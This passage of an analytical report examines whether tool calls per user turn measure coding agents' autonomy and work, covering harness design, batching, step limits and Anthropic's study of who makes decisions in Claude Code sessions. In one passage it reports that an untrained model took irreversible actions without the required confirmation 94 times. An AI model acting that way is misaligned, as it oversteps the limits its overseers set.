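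Another method is to run the same set of tasks with the old and new versions whenever the tools or the model change. Suppose a product averages 10 calls per user turn, and the average falls to 8 after it adds a code-execution interface. If the new version needs 40% fewer calls on the test tasks, the old one would have needed about 8/0.6, or 13.3, to do what users now ask. The work per user turn therefore grew by about a third, even though the published count fell by 20%. The test tasks need to resemble what the product's users do, because a set made up mostly of debugging would give a much smaller adjustment than one made up of new features.

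## Parallel calls, batching and harness design

An agent that has to read three files can request them one at a time, reading each before requesting the next, or request all three in a single response. Both approaches make three calls per user turn, but the first takes three steps and the second takes one. With the single response, the model chooses all three files before seeing what is in any of them.

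The harness affects which of these happens. It can also read the files before the model starts, so the agent makes no calls.

### Several calls in one response

Developers refer to tool calls in the same response as parallel calls, although the harness may run them one at a time. *Parallel Tool Calling*, from the agent software company Letta, describes one setting that controls whether the model can request several calls at once and another that controls whether a given tool can run alongside others.

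Claude can make parallel calls by default, according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, and developers can limit it to one call per response. The same page has a sample system prompt for encouraging more parallel calls, with instructions to read three files with three simultaneous calls and to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls".

Telling an agent to make calls in parallel can raise the number of calls while lowering the number of steps. Suppose a function is equally likely to be in any of three files. An agent that opens them one by one and stops when it finds the function makes two calls in two steps on average. An agent that opens all three at once always makes three calls in one step.

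Two calls are independent if neither needs the other's result and neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Two file reads are independent by this definition. The agent in Anthropic's example requested an edit to `auth.ts` and a test run in one response, but these calls are not independent. The test command doesn't need the text that the edit returns, but if it ran first, it would test the old code.

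*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) turns this into a rule that software can check. Each tool in their simulated office declares which data it reads and which it changes. If one call changes data that a later call reads or changes, the software runs them in order. It can run the remaining calls at the same time.

### Tool programs and batching

Ordinary parallel calls can't pass results to each other, because the model writes all of them before any has run. Kovalenko and Redchych's *tool programs*, published in October 2026, remove this limit. For example, when a call needs a meeting's ID, the model can write a reference to the ID of the first event found by an earlier search. The harness runs the search, fills in the ID and runs the second call, all within one step.

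A tool program can do much less than the Python programs in a code-execution interface. It can select part of an earlier result, but it can't do arithmetic or loop. Each call also remains a separate request in the model's response, so a log of the response still shows every call.

*Batching* means giving one call a list of inputs. The simulated office has a tool that completes one task and another that completes a whole list of them. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the five tasks left over from a project and mark them as complete:

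| How the agent does it | Tool calls | Steps with tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 6 | 6 |
| One search, then five parallel calls | 6 | 2 |
| One search, then one batch call | 2 | 2 |
| One search and one batch call in a tool program | 2 | 1 |

Making the calls in parallel reduces the number of steps from six to two but leaves the number of calls at six. Batching the five completions into one call reduces both steps and calls to two. The user sent the same message and got the same result in all four cases, but calls per user turn is 6 in the first two cases and 2 in the other two.

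A developer can also offer a general batch tool that wraps calls to several tools. Anthropic's March 2025 recipe, *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool*, uses one to get Claude to group its requests. Checking the weather in three cities then appears as one call, which the developer's code unpacks into three. If the developer later drops the batch tool because a newer model makes parallel calls without it, the count for the same request triples.

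In Kovalenko and Redchych's main test, a small model they had trained on such tasks solved 99.4% of 498 tasks with tool programs and all of them when it made one call at a time. Tool programs cut the number of steps with tool calls by 41%. Total model responses fell by only 25%, presumably because they include responses that ask the user for confirmation or give the final answer. The untrained model never used a reference to an earlier result, so offering this feature doesn't guarantee a model will use it.

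### Which count reflects decisions

Calls can far outnumber steps, as they do in Guo's synthetic research logs. Assistant messages that call tools there contain 3.27 calls on average, with a median of 3. About 95% contain five or fewer, and the largest contains 13. The average log's 104 calls therefore fit into about 32 steps. At the 1.2 calls per step that Zhu and colleagues found among coding agents, they would take 87 steps.

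*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what individual components inside smaller language models do. In each iteration, the agent analyses the latest experimental results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 calls over 4.5 iterations per component, or about three calls per iteration.

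The figure of 14.2 calls counts the tool runs the agent requested, but the agent had only four or five chances to change its mind in response to new evidence. Steps are therefore the better count of decisions a model makes after seeing results. If a user turn contains *s* model responses and nobody interrupts, the model has seen new tool results before *s* − 1 of them, or three of the four responses in the `auth.ts` example.

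A step count still doesn't measure how much the model decides. Choosing 13 searches at once involves more choices than choosing one, even though the model bases all 13 on the same information. A step count can also leave out risks in a tool program. If two meetings have the same title and the model's program moves "the first event found", the program may move the wrong one without the model seeing that there were two.

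Whether one counts calls or steps matters less for many coding agents than for Guo's research agents. *TraceDance* reports 2.2 calls per step in Claude Code, but much lower rates are also common. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han's (2026) comparison of coding harnesses, one model averaged between 1.05 and 1.11 calls per step.

### What the harness supplies, checks and asks for

The harness affects the count more directly when it does work that the model would otherwise do through tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open coding agents, including Codex and OpenCode but not Claude Code, which Anthropic distributes without readable source code. The paper doesn't measure the agents' performance, so it explains how their designs could change the count but not by how much.

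Aider is the most extreme case of automatic checking, because its model has no tools to call. The user chooses the files and the model writes its edits as text. Aider applies the edits, runs the tests and a linter (a program that looks for likely errors in code), and sends any failures back to the model to fix. This can repeat several times without user input. Three rounds of editing and testing would count as six tool calls in an agent that uses a separate tool for each step, but as none in Aider.

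Agentless, another of the 13, runs a fixed series of scripts that locate a bug, generate possible fixes (20 by default) and choose one by majority vote. Its main version gives the model no tools either, so calls per user turn would be zero even if a person left it to fix a bug unattended.

The opposite can happen in DARS-Agent, which tries several alternatives at certain points. To return to an earlier point, it resets its environment and replays every action up to that point. Going back to the 20th action means running 20 actions again, even though the model requested each only once. As with automatic retries, only a log of executed commands would show the repeats.

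**Loading information in advance.** Aider gives the model a map of the project that ranks files by how closely the rest of the code depends on them. Most of the agents in Rombaut's comparison let the model search for what it needs. If a harness loads three files that the model would have read in separate calls, it removes three calls without changing what the person delegated.

Haklay and colleagues tested a version of their system in which the model made no tool calls. They ran a fixed set of experiments in advance and gave Claude all the results in one prompt. Its explanations matched those of human researchers about as well as the agent's explanations did when it made 14 calls per component. The comparison is imperfect because Claude may have remembered some of the published explanations or guessed them from superficial clues.

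GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a short tool response can lead to additional calls if it leaves out something the agent needs. A developer who trims tool output to save money may therefore lengthen runs.

A system prompt or a project's instruction file can tell an agent to test its work often. If the agent makes ten edits, testing after each one takes nine more calls than testing once at the end. These extra calls may make little difference to the result. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that added or removed test writing changed the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

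Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code, which left Claude Opus 5 with no way to run tests. It solved 34 of 45 difficult programming tasks and took 26 steps per task. In three ordinary runs, it solved 35 or 36 tasks and took between 32 and 39 steps per task. Removing the shell also removed other commands, so testing may account for only part of the difference.

Kovalenko and Redchych's system prompt requires the model to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. To cancel a meeting, the agent finds it, proposes the cancellation and waits for a reply before deleting it. The two tool calls, to find and delete the meeting, are spread over two user turns, so the ratio is one call per turn instead of two.

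Even with the harness's rule in its prompt, the untrained model took an irreversible action, such as deleting or sending something, without confirmation 94 times in the 498 tasks. After training, it never did. The number of user turns therefore depended on both the rule and how well the model followed it.

Some harnesses also require a call to end the run. The agent in *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025), for example, has to call `task_done`. One extra call hardly matters in a run of 50, but it would raise Zhu and colleagues' median of two calls per request to three.

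### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han ran the same models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. They used 45 programming tasks that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. For two of the models, they report the average number of steps per task:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88 | 80 | 55 |
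| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 104 | 141 | 88 |

Each run was a single user turn. GLM-5.3-Flash made about 98 tool calls per turn in Claude Code and 59 in OpenCode, a difference of 67%, although it was delegated no more work in Claude Code. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance.

The ranking of harnesses by step count also depends on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash took the most steps in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the most in mini-SWE-agent. So, as with tool granularity, no single multiplier can correct for the difference between harnesses.

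Liu and Han compared whole products, so their results don't show which part of a harness lengthened the runs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) comes closer to isolating one part because it gave three harnesses nearly identical system prompts. Goose, unlike OpenCode, loads a list of the project's files before the model starts. On 50 command-line tasks, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 18 turns in Goose and 22 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 25 in Goose and 27 in OpenCode.

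Those differences are in the direction we would expect if loading the file list saved some searching, but they are weak evidence because the harnesses also differed in their tools and run limits. Goose limited each run to 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit and some of its runs went past 60 turns. Vats and Golev also caution that each harness defines a turn in its own way, so the averages may not measure the same thing.

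*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of programming problems, offers a larger comparison of outcomes, with three models attempting 642 tasks in three harnesses. The harness explained just 0.3% of the variation in whether a task was solved, although Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the mini-SWE-agent harness as in the Pi harness. This difference is in tokens rather than tool calls, but like Liu and Han's result, it supports the conclusion that a harness can greatly change how a model works without much changing how often it succeeds.

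### Telling the agent how many steps remain

Gao and Peng changed only the stopping rule of one harness. They gave an agent 100 programming tasks and first let it work without a limit. Then they limited each model to the 75th percentile of its earlier run lengths. They added a reminder after every tool result of how many steps the agent had left.

| Model | Total steps, no limit | Total steps, with limit | Change | Tasks solved |
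|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,704 | 4,958 | −13% | 75 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,925 | 2,808 | −28% | 63 → 65 |
| GPT 4.1 | 5,641 | 4,695 | −17% | 62 → 57 |

Cutting off the longest runs would have lowered the totals even if the agents had ignored the reminders. But the agents also seem to have worked differently. Gao and Peng rescored the original runs as if each had stopped at the limit, and found that Claude would have solved 63 tasks, compared with the 71 it solved with the reminders.

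In a second experiment, Claude could still take up to 64 steps, but it was at first told it had 52 and got the other 12 only if it ran out. Total steps fell by a further 9%, to 4,532, and Claude solved 70 tasks. Because the maximum hadn't changed, most of this drop probably came from what Claude was told. A company could make a similar change to its prompts and see shorter runs, even if its users trusted the agent as much as before.

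### Changes to Claude Code in 2025

Claude Code changed a great deal while the average longest run among Anthropic's staff rose from 9.8 to 21.2 tool calls. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) and a version history by Claude Fast (2025), an independent website, list dates for several of the changes.

| Public release in 2025 | Change | Possible effect on the longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | A toolkit for running Claude Code from other programs | Longer, if programs started jobs that no person followed up |
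| 18 June | Connections to remote MCP servers | Longer, if agents had more tools to use |
| 30 June | Hooks, which run a developer's commands at set points | Longer if failed checks led to more edits, shorter if hooks replaced calls |
| 24 July | Custom subagents | Longer if the count included subagents' calls, shorter if it didn't |
| 28 July | A hook that runs when a session starts | Shorter, if it loaded information that the agent would have looked up |

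These dates are only a rough guide to what the staff were using, since employees may get features before the public does. ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes* lists another hook under version 1.0.54. It runs when the user submits a message, and it too could shorten runs by adding information before the model starts. The study covered Anthropic's own staff, so it can't have been affected by new customers who joined when Claude Code became available on the Pro and Max subscriptions on 4 June.

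The models changed as well. In its documentation from that summer, Anthropic described the new Claude 4 models as excellent at parallel calls and warned that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 might make fewer of them. Grouping the same calls into fewer responses wouldn't lengthen a run measured in calls, so the newer models would have had to request extra files or searches that the older one would have skipped. If the number of steps had stayed the same, each response would have needed about 2.2 times as many calls to explain the whole increase.

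None of these sources shows how much any change affected run length. One way to measure this would be to run the February and August versions of Claude Code with the same model on the same tasks. Liu and Han did this for a later period, running Claude Opus 5 in a release from September 2025 and in one from a year later. The model took 26 steps per task in the older release and 32 to 39 in the newer one, and solved about the same number of tasks in both.

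The older release left extended thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it responds) off by default. This may not explain its shorter runs, because turning thinking off in the newer Claude Code made runs longer for the two other models that Liu and Han tested this way. For one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the median rose from about 104 steps to 126.

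## Whether more calls mean the agent decides more

If calls per user turn double while a company's counting rules, tools and harness stay the same, the agent may be making choices that people used to make. But people may also be giving it instructions that take more calls to carry out, while still making the important choices themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* provides the best evidence on this. It examines the number of actions per prompt and who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

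### Planning and execution decisions

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session, list the meaningful decisions in it, and sort them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to either the user or Claude, and Anthropic used these labels to calculate the user's share of each kind of decision in every session.

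For example, a shop owner might ask Claude to let customers download receipts, to offer them only as PDFs, to use the PDF library the shop already has, and to stop when the existing tests pass. The owner has made three planning decisions (the feature, the format and the stopping point) and one execution decision (the library). Claude decides to leave out refunded orders, which is a planning decision. It also makes four execution decisions: which file to edit, how to structure the code, what to name the new function and which test command to run. The owner therefore made three quarters of the planning decisions and one fifth of the execution decisions.

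The real averages were close to this. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to build it), and Claude made the rest.

These shares don't show how much there was to decide. If Claude makes the only planning decision in a session, its share is 100%, whether it chooses the colour of a button or the design of an accounting system. An agent could also take on much larger jobs over time while its share of the decisions stayed the same.

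### The link between actions and decisions

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt. Its examples of actions are reading files, editing code and running commands, so an action is roughly a tool call. The main report doesn't explain how Anthropic counted subagents, failed calls or bookkeeping.

| Sessions | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
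| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| User appears to be a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User appears to be an expert at the task | about 12 |

The average of 10 is similar to the averages from SWE-chat and from Zhu and colleagues. The second and third rows are the best direct evidence that the count is related to how much users delegate. Claude took about twice as many actions per prompt when it controlled the planning as when the user controlled the execution. This difference would be unlikely within a single product if run length depended only on tools and harnesses.

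However, one of the two rows is about execution and the other is about planning, so they aren't opposites. The natural comparison for the figure of 16 would be the number of actions in sessions where the user made over 80% of the planning decisions, but the main report doesn't give it.

Arithmetic may also explain part of the result for execution. Suppose a user's prompt settles four execution decisions, and Claude makes one more for every four calls. After 4 calls, the user has made four of the five decisions, or 80%. After 16 calls, the user has made four of eight, or 50%. The user's share falls even though the instructions and Claude's freedom are the same in both cases. Sessions in which users "control" execution would therefore tend to have shorter runs, even if control had no effect on run length.

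This problem is probably smaller for planning, since an agent can make many calls without changing the goal or the approach. The figure of 16 is therefore more convincing than the figure of 8, but it could still reflect the size of the task. For example, a one-line request for a whole website leaves most of the planning to Claude, and the website also takes many calls to build. The main report doesn't adjust either figure for the kind of work or the value of the task.

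A small number of very long runs could also account for much of the difference. According to Anthropic's footnotes, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions and more than 500 in about one session in 2,300. If the overall figure of 10 is an ordinary average across sessions, that 2% contributes at least 2 of the 10 actions, and the other 98% average no more than about 8.2. If another group's ordinary sessions also averaged 8.2 actions, but 8% of its sessions averaged 100, its overall average would be about 15.5, nearly the same as the 16 when Claude controlled the planning. The typical session in the two groups could therefore be much more alike than the averages of 8 and 16 suggest.

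Even if the averages are accurate, they don't help much in judging a single session, because they differ by a factor of two while individual sessions range from a few actions per prompt to several hundred. A run of 20 calls could easily come from a session in which the user planned everything.

### Why experts' prompts lead to more actions

The same model rated each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-level scale. The rating was based on how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. Expertise is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles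 an unusual case.

In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Anthropic found this gap in every kind of work and at every level of task value.

Longer runs may therefore not mean less human direction. The accountant has made most of the important decisions in one message, and Claude may then need 30 calls to write the script, run it on last month's accounts and fix the errors. A novice might write only that a spreadsheet is wrong and ask Claude to fix it. Claude then has to decide what "wrong" means, but it may read the file, change one formula and report back after three calls. Measured by calls per user turn, Claude would look ten times as autonomous with the accountant, although it had more say over the goal with the novice.

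Much of the raw gap disappears when Anthropic compares similar sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, task value, month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions per prompt. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the adjusted difference is roughly:

$$1.09^4 \approx 1.41$$

An expert's prompt would therefore lead to about 41% more actions than a novice's in a comparable session, whereas the raw figure for experts (12) is 140% higher than the one for novices (5). The adjusted effect is still statistically significant but fairly modest, and most of the raw gap seems to come from differences between experts' and novices' sessions.

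Experts may take on more valuable tasks because they know what to ask for. If so, controlling for task value removes part of the effect of expertise. However, Anthropic doesn't list experience with Claude Code among its controls. Its earlier study found that experienced users were more likely to let Claude act without approving each step, and some of them are presumably also experts in their field. Part of the 9% could therefore come from familiarity with Claude Code.

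There are at least three ways to explain what remains:

- **Clearer instructions.** Experts settle more of the questions in advance, so Claude can do more before it needs to hear from them again.
- **More delegation.** Experts can judge the result when it arrives, so they are comfortable leaving more of the decisions to Claude.
- **More checking.** Experts ask Claude to verify more, and each test or comparison adds calls. Requests for verification are also one of the signals behind the expertise rating, so this explanation is partly built into the measure.

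Claude's share of the planning decisions would help distinguish the first two explanations. It should rise with the user's expertise if experts delegate more decisions, and stay level or fall if they mainly give clearer instructions. Anthropic has labels for both expertise and decision share in the same sessions, but the main report doesn't show how one varies with the other. It only describes decision attribution as measuring who makes the substantive decisions, and actions per prompt as measuring how much autonomous activity each prompt triggers.

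The success rates make it less likely that novices' runs are short because they supervise more closely. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as met and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. By this standard, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions where something went wrong, 19% of the novice ones ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. Some short runs probably come from people who didn't know what to ask for next.

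### Decisions made before the long run

Interviews and surveys of developers give some support to the idea that clear instructions lead to long runs. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that some put most of their effort into planning so they would have less to supervise later. Some had the agent interview them to find missing details. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch.

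Suppose a user discusses a plan with an agent over three turns, in which the agent makes 1, 2 and 1 tool calls. The user then tells it to go ahead, and it makes 36 calls. The session has four user turns and averages 10 calls per turn, much like a typical session in Anthropic's data. The user made the main decisions in the first three turns, and the agent carried them out in the fourth.

Another user might start with a vague request that leads to 36 calls and then ask for three small changes that take 1, 2 and 1 calls. The average is again 10 and the longest run is again 36, but this time the agent made most of the decisions during the long run.

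The call count can't distinguish these two sessions, but Anthropic's decision shares should. Anthropic calculates the shares for whole sessions, though, so they don't show whether Claude makes more of the decisions in long turns than in short ones. That matters because people who use the count to measure autonomy usually want to know what a long run of calls means.

According to Plushcap's summary of a study by Suproteem Sarkar at the University of Chicago, experienced developers using the coding tool Cursor were also more likely to write a plan before coding. They accepted agent-written code more often too, by 6% for each standard deviation of experience. This could mean that they trusted the agent more or that their plans led to better code, so it doesn't settle the question either.

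Other studies suggest that experienced developers give agents smaller tasks. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99. The developers kept control by planning and actively supervising the agents, and gave them only a few tasks at a time. Robbes and colleagues describe an earlier study of 19 Cursor users in which developers who delegated a whole task were less successful than those who split it into subtasks. Splitting a task usually means sending more messages, so the more successful developers in that study probably had fewer calls per user turn, the opposite of the pattern in Anthropic's data.

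These results may not conflict. Both studies were small and involved older agents, which may have needed closer supervision. Years of programming experience are also different from expertise at the task, which is what Anthropic rated. Still, skilled users may not have longer runs in every product.

People also make decisions that session logs don't record, such as doing a task without an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. Developers could give more than one reason. If they had delegated those tasks, the sessions would probably have contained many corrections and short runs. Leaving those sessions out raises the average number of calls per user turn, even though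 the developers kept the whole task in each case.

### Doing more of the work while the user still directs

SWE-chat offers a limited check from outside Anthropic. Baumann and colleagues divide sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions, which they call "vibe coding", the agent wrote more than 99% of that code. In 25%, the human wrote all of the code and used the agent for things like explanations and debugging. The paper doesn't compare run length with who made the decisions.

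Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and this rate was similar whether the agent had written all of the code or none. If agents that did more of the work also made more of the decisions, the rate should have been lower in the vibe-coding sessions. Even in those sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker" (36.7% of sessions), who has a stable goal and gives precise corrections.

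So an agent can write nearly all the code while the user still directs it closely. This evidence is limited because a language model assigned these labels too, and its pushback labels matched those of human annotators in 79% of test cases. Pushback also comes after a run has finished, so it doesn't show who made the decisions during the run. A user may correct an agent because it made a choice the user had wanted to make.

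Anthropic's method has a similar difficulty with decisions that more than one party shaped. Suppose Claude stores dates as text and the user later tells it to use a proper date format. One could credit that decision to Claude, the user or both. The same is true when Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, or when Claude follows a project's instruction file that an agent wrote at the user's request. The main report describes only two options for who gets credit, the user and Claude.

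### How reliable the decision labels are

Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence that the classifiers can identify the type of work, but little evidence that they can identify who made a decision, which no automatic record contains. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions. Two models can share mistakes, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

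Baumann and colleagues independently tested 11 models on a related task, labelling users by how they worked. Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, matching the human labels in 46 of 100 sessions, while the model they chose matched them in 69. Anthropic's task and instructions were different, so its labels may be much more accurate. But the test suggests that judging who is in charge of a coding session is hard for a model, and that the choice of model matters.

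The effect of classification errors depends on whether they are related to run length. Suppose 30% of the sessions classified as ones where Claude controlled the planning were actually ordinary sessions with 10 actions per prompt. The rest would have to average (16 − 3)/0.7, or about 18.6, to give the reported 16. Random errors like these would make the link look weaker than it is. But the model classifies each session from the whole transcript, including every call. If it tends to label Claude as in charge whenever Claude did a lot, the errors would create a false link. Expertise ratings have the same weakness, since long, sophisticated work may make the person who asked for it look more expert.

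Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes another general problem with this kind of analysis. When a question requires Claude to judge every conversation, it does so even when a conversation offers little evidence. The appendix recommends including an option such as "n/a". A session in which the user asks Claude to rename a variable may contain no real planning decision, so a forced answer could put it at either end of the scale.

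That appendix accompanies a pilot in which outside researchers used Anthropic's analysis tool. Anthropic reports that one of the studies, by Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of about 250,000 conversations. This doesn't confirm the finding that people make 70% of planning decisions, because the Stanford figure is a share of conversations, not decisions, and comes from the Claude.ai chat product instead of Claude Code. Both figures also rely on Claude's reading of the transcripts, so they could share the same errors.

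Messages that no person wrote can distort both the call count and the decision shares. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark based on realistic requests, reviewed the opening prompts of SWE-chat sessions and found that agents or tools had produced more than half of them. A classifier that attributed the decisions in those prompts to a user would overstate human control.

Anthropic reduces this problem by excluding sessions from software development kits, third-party code editors and "headless" mode, in which someone runs a single prompt from the command line. Many of these sessions are automated. But Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity, and it includes many of the cases when nobody is there to redirect the agent. The link between actions and decisions could be quite different in non-interactive use. For example, a nightly job might make hundreds of calls while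 following a detailed script that a person wrote.

The main report also doesn't show how decision shares changed from month to month. The work changed over the seven months, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19% and the estimated value of the average session rising by 27%. If actions per prompt also rose, monthly decision shares would help show whether Claude was making more of the decisions or people were giving it bigger jobs. To find out whether Claude makes more of the decisions in longer turns, Anthropic could calculate the shares for each user turn and compare long and short turns from the same user on the same kind of task.

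## Whether more calls mean more work done

The number of tool calls might indicate how much work an agent does, even if it doesn't show who makes the decisions. "Work" can mean the operations the agent performs, the difficulty of its task or the useful results it produces, and these can differ widely.

Suppose a company wants to rename a function that appears in 200 files. One agent writes a script that makes every change in a single call. Another edits the files one at a time but misspells the new name in half of them, so a developer undoes those edits. A third agent is asked to fix a rare crash that would take an expert a day to track down. It finds the cause after 15 calls and fixes it by changing one line.

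| Agent | Tool calls | Files changed | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1 | 200 | Easy | 200 correct files |
| Single edits | 200 | 200 | Easy | 100 correct files |
| Crash | 15 | 1 | A day for an expert | The crash is gone |

The agent that made single edits used by far the most calls, although its task was easy and it finished only half of it. The number of calls per operation depends mostly on how much each tool does in one call. Researchers have begun to test the separate questions of whether the number of calls tracks task difficulty and whether it tracks results.

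### Calls and task size

In October 2026, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, reported on 6,840 small programming tasks that they had generated so that they could change one thing at a time. They varied the number of functions to edit, the number of irrelevant functions in the way, the length of a calculation the agent had to work out, and the number of instructions. Each ranged from 5 to 200. Six models attempted the tasks in GitHub Copilot's harness, and a small language model sorted their tool calls into categories:

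| Type of call | Example | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changing lines in a file | 36% |
| Read | Viewing a file | 22% |
| Analyse | Working out which functions depend on which | 14% |
| Search | Looking for a function's name | 11% |
| Test | Running test cases | 8% |
| Other | Installing a package | 9% |

In a sample, 94% of these labels agreed with those of a human annotator.

The agents solved nearly all the tasks, even the largest, except when they had to follow very many instructions. Having more functions to edit didn't lead to more edit calls, because agents often wrote scripts to make the changes. Calls for reading and analysis increased with task size for three of the four variables. In these tasks, the number of calls therefore depended somewhat on how much code the agent had to understand and very little on how much it changed.

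### Why longer runs fail more often

Balepur and colleagues then looked at more realistic work, using published logs of six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software projects. Humans estimated how long a person would need to fix each issue, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Agents generally read, analysed, tested and edited more on tasks with longer estimates, which supports using the count as a rough sign of difficulty.

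But more calls also went with more failures. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with success, where −1 would mean that higher values always went with failure and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Reading and analysing calls combined | −0.200 |
| Reading calls | −0.171 |
| Lines edited | −0.159 |
| Analysing calls | −0.158 |
| All tool calls | −0.157 |
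| Edit calls | −0.151 |

Reading and analysing calls have the strongest correlation with failure of any measure tested, but it is still weak. They account for 4% of the variation in success (the square of the correlation), and all tool calls account for about 2.5%. The differences between the rows are also small, so the ranking alone is not much evidence that agents find understanding code harder than editing it.

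Nor do these correlations show that extra calls make an agent more likely to fail. Difficult tasks need more calls and also fail more often, which can produce a negative correlation even if extra calls help. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of four kinds of run:

| Task | Calls | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 80% |
| Easy | 20 | 90% |
| Hard | 40 | 20% |
| Hard | 60 | 30% |

Longer runs succeed more often on both kinds of task. If you ignore difficulty, though, the pattern reverses, and runs of 40 or more calls succeed 25% of the time, compared with 85% for shorter runs.

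Failure can also cause extra calls, because a stuck agent may keep trying. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuous software development, one harness allowed up to 3,000 iterations per milestone and resumed sessions automatically, so agents could retry many times. Running GPT-5.3-Codex this way took 18.75 hours. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests agents on upgrading software from one version to the next, found that most models gained little after the first 200 steps.

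Balepur and colleagues checked that their ranking wasn't just due to differences between the six models, but that check didn't adjust for task difficulty. One way to adjust for it would be to run the same model on the same task many times and compare its long runs with its short ones.

The researchers built a new task in which they could control how much code the agent had to understand. Each agent received two pieces of code that did mostly the same thing in different ways, and had to move the shared functionality into one place, leaving only the differences behind. As the researchers increased the length of each piece from 5 lines to 200, analysing calls rose sharply and success fell. The merged code still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases, and most failures came from agents leaving too many lines unmerged.

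Reading and analysing calls had also risen in several of the earlier tasks, where the agents kept succeeding. A rise in these calls can therefore mean that the tasks got bigger, but it does not show whether the agent is succeeding at them.

### How much agent-written code people keep

Baumann and colleagues measured results more directly by tracking each line that agents wrote in SWE-chat. They replayed every call that changed a file and compared the outcome with what the developer committed. Only 59.4% of the lines ended up in a commit. Users deleted 29.8%, and the agent itself had replaced most of the rest.

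The calls that produced the discarded lines still count in full. If you leave out the lines that the agent replaced, the share of lines that reached a commit rises to 65.4%. That figure may be fairer, since rewriting a first draft is a normal part of programming.

Both figures are probably too high, because SWE-chat leaves out abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could affect their ratings of session success, which average 73.2 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. By the same arithmetic, only 47.5% of all agent-written code would have reached a commit if a fifth of it came from abandoned sessions.

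The researchers also had to limit this analysis to the 48% of sessions they could match clearly to committed code. They were less likely to have missed code that users kept in another form, because 92 of the 100 deleted pieces they checked by hand didn't reappear in the commit at all.

Committed code is an incomplete measure of useful results. The most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. An agent can make 20 calls to answer such a request well without writing any code.

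Code that people keep can still be flawed. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. But the commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many potential security flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more of this code because they checked it less carefully.

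Activity and results can also grow at different rates. In the April 2026 version of the dataset, only 44.3% of agent-written lines reached a commit. While that share rose to 59.4%, calls per prompt rose by about 55%. If the number of lines written per call had stayed the same, the number of lines kept per prompt would have roughly doubled:

$$1.55 \times \frac{59.4}{44.3} \approx 2.1$$

In that case, the call count would have understated the growth in results. But the mix of projects and products changed too much between the two versions for the comparison to show that agents improved this quickly.

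### 6,382 calls for a similar score

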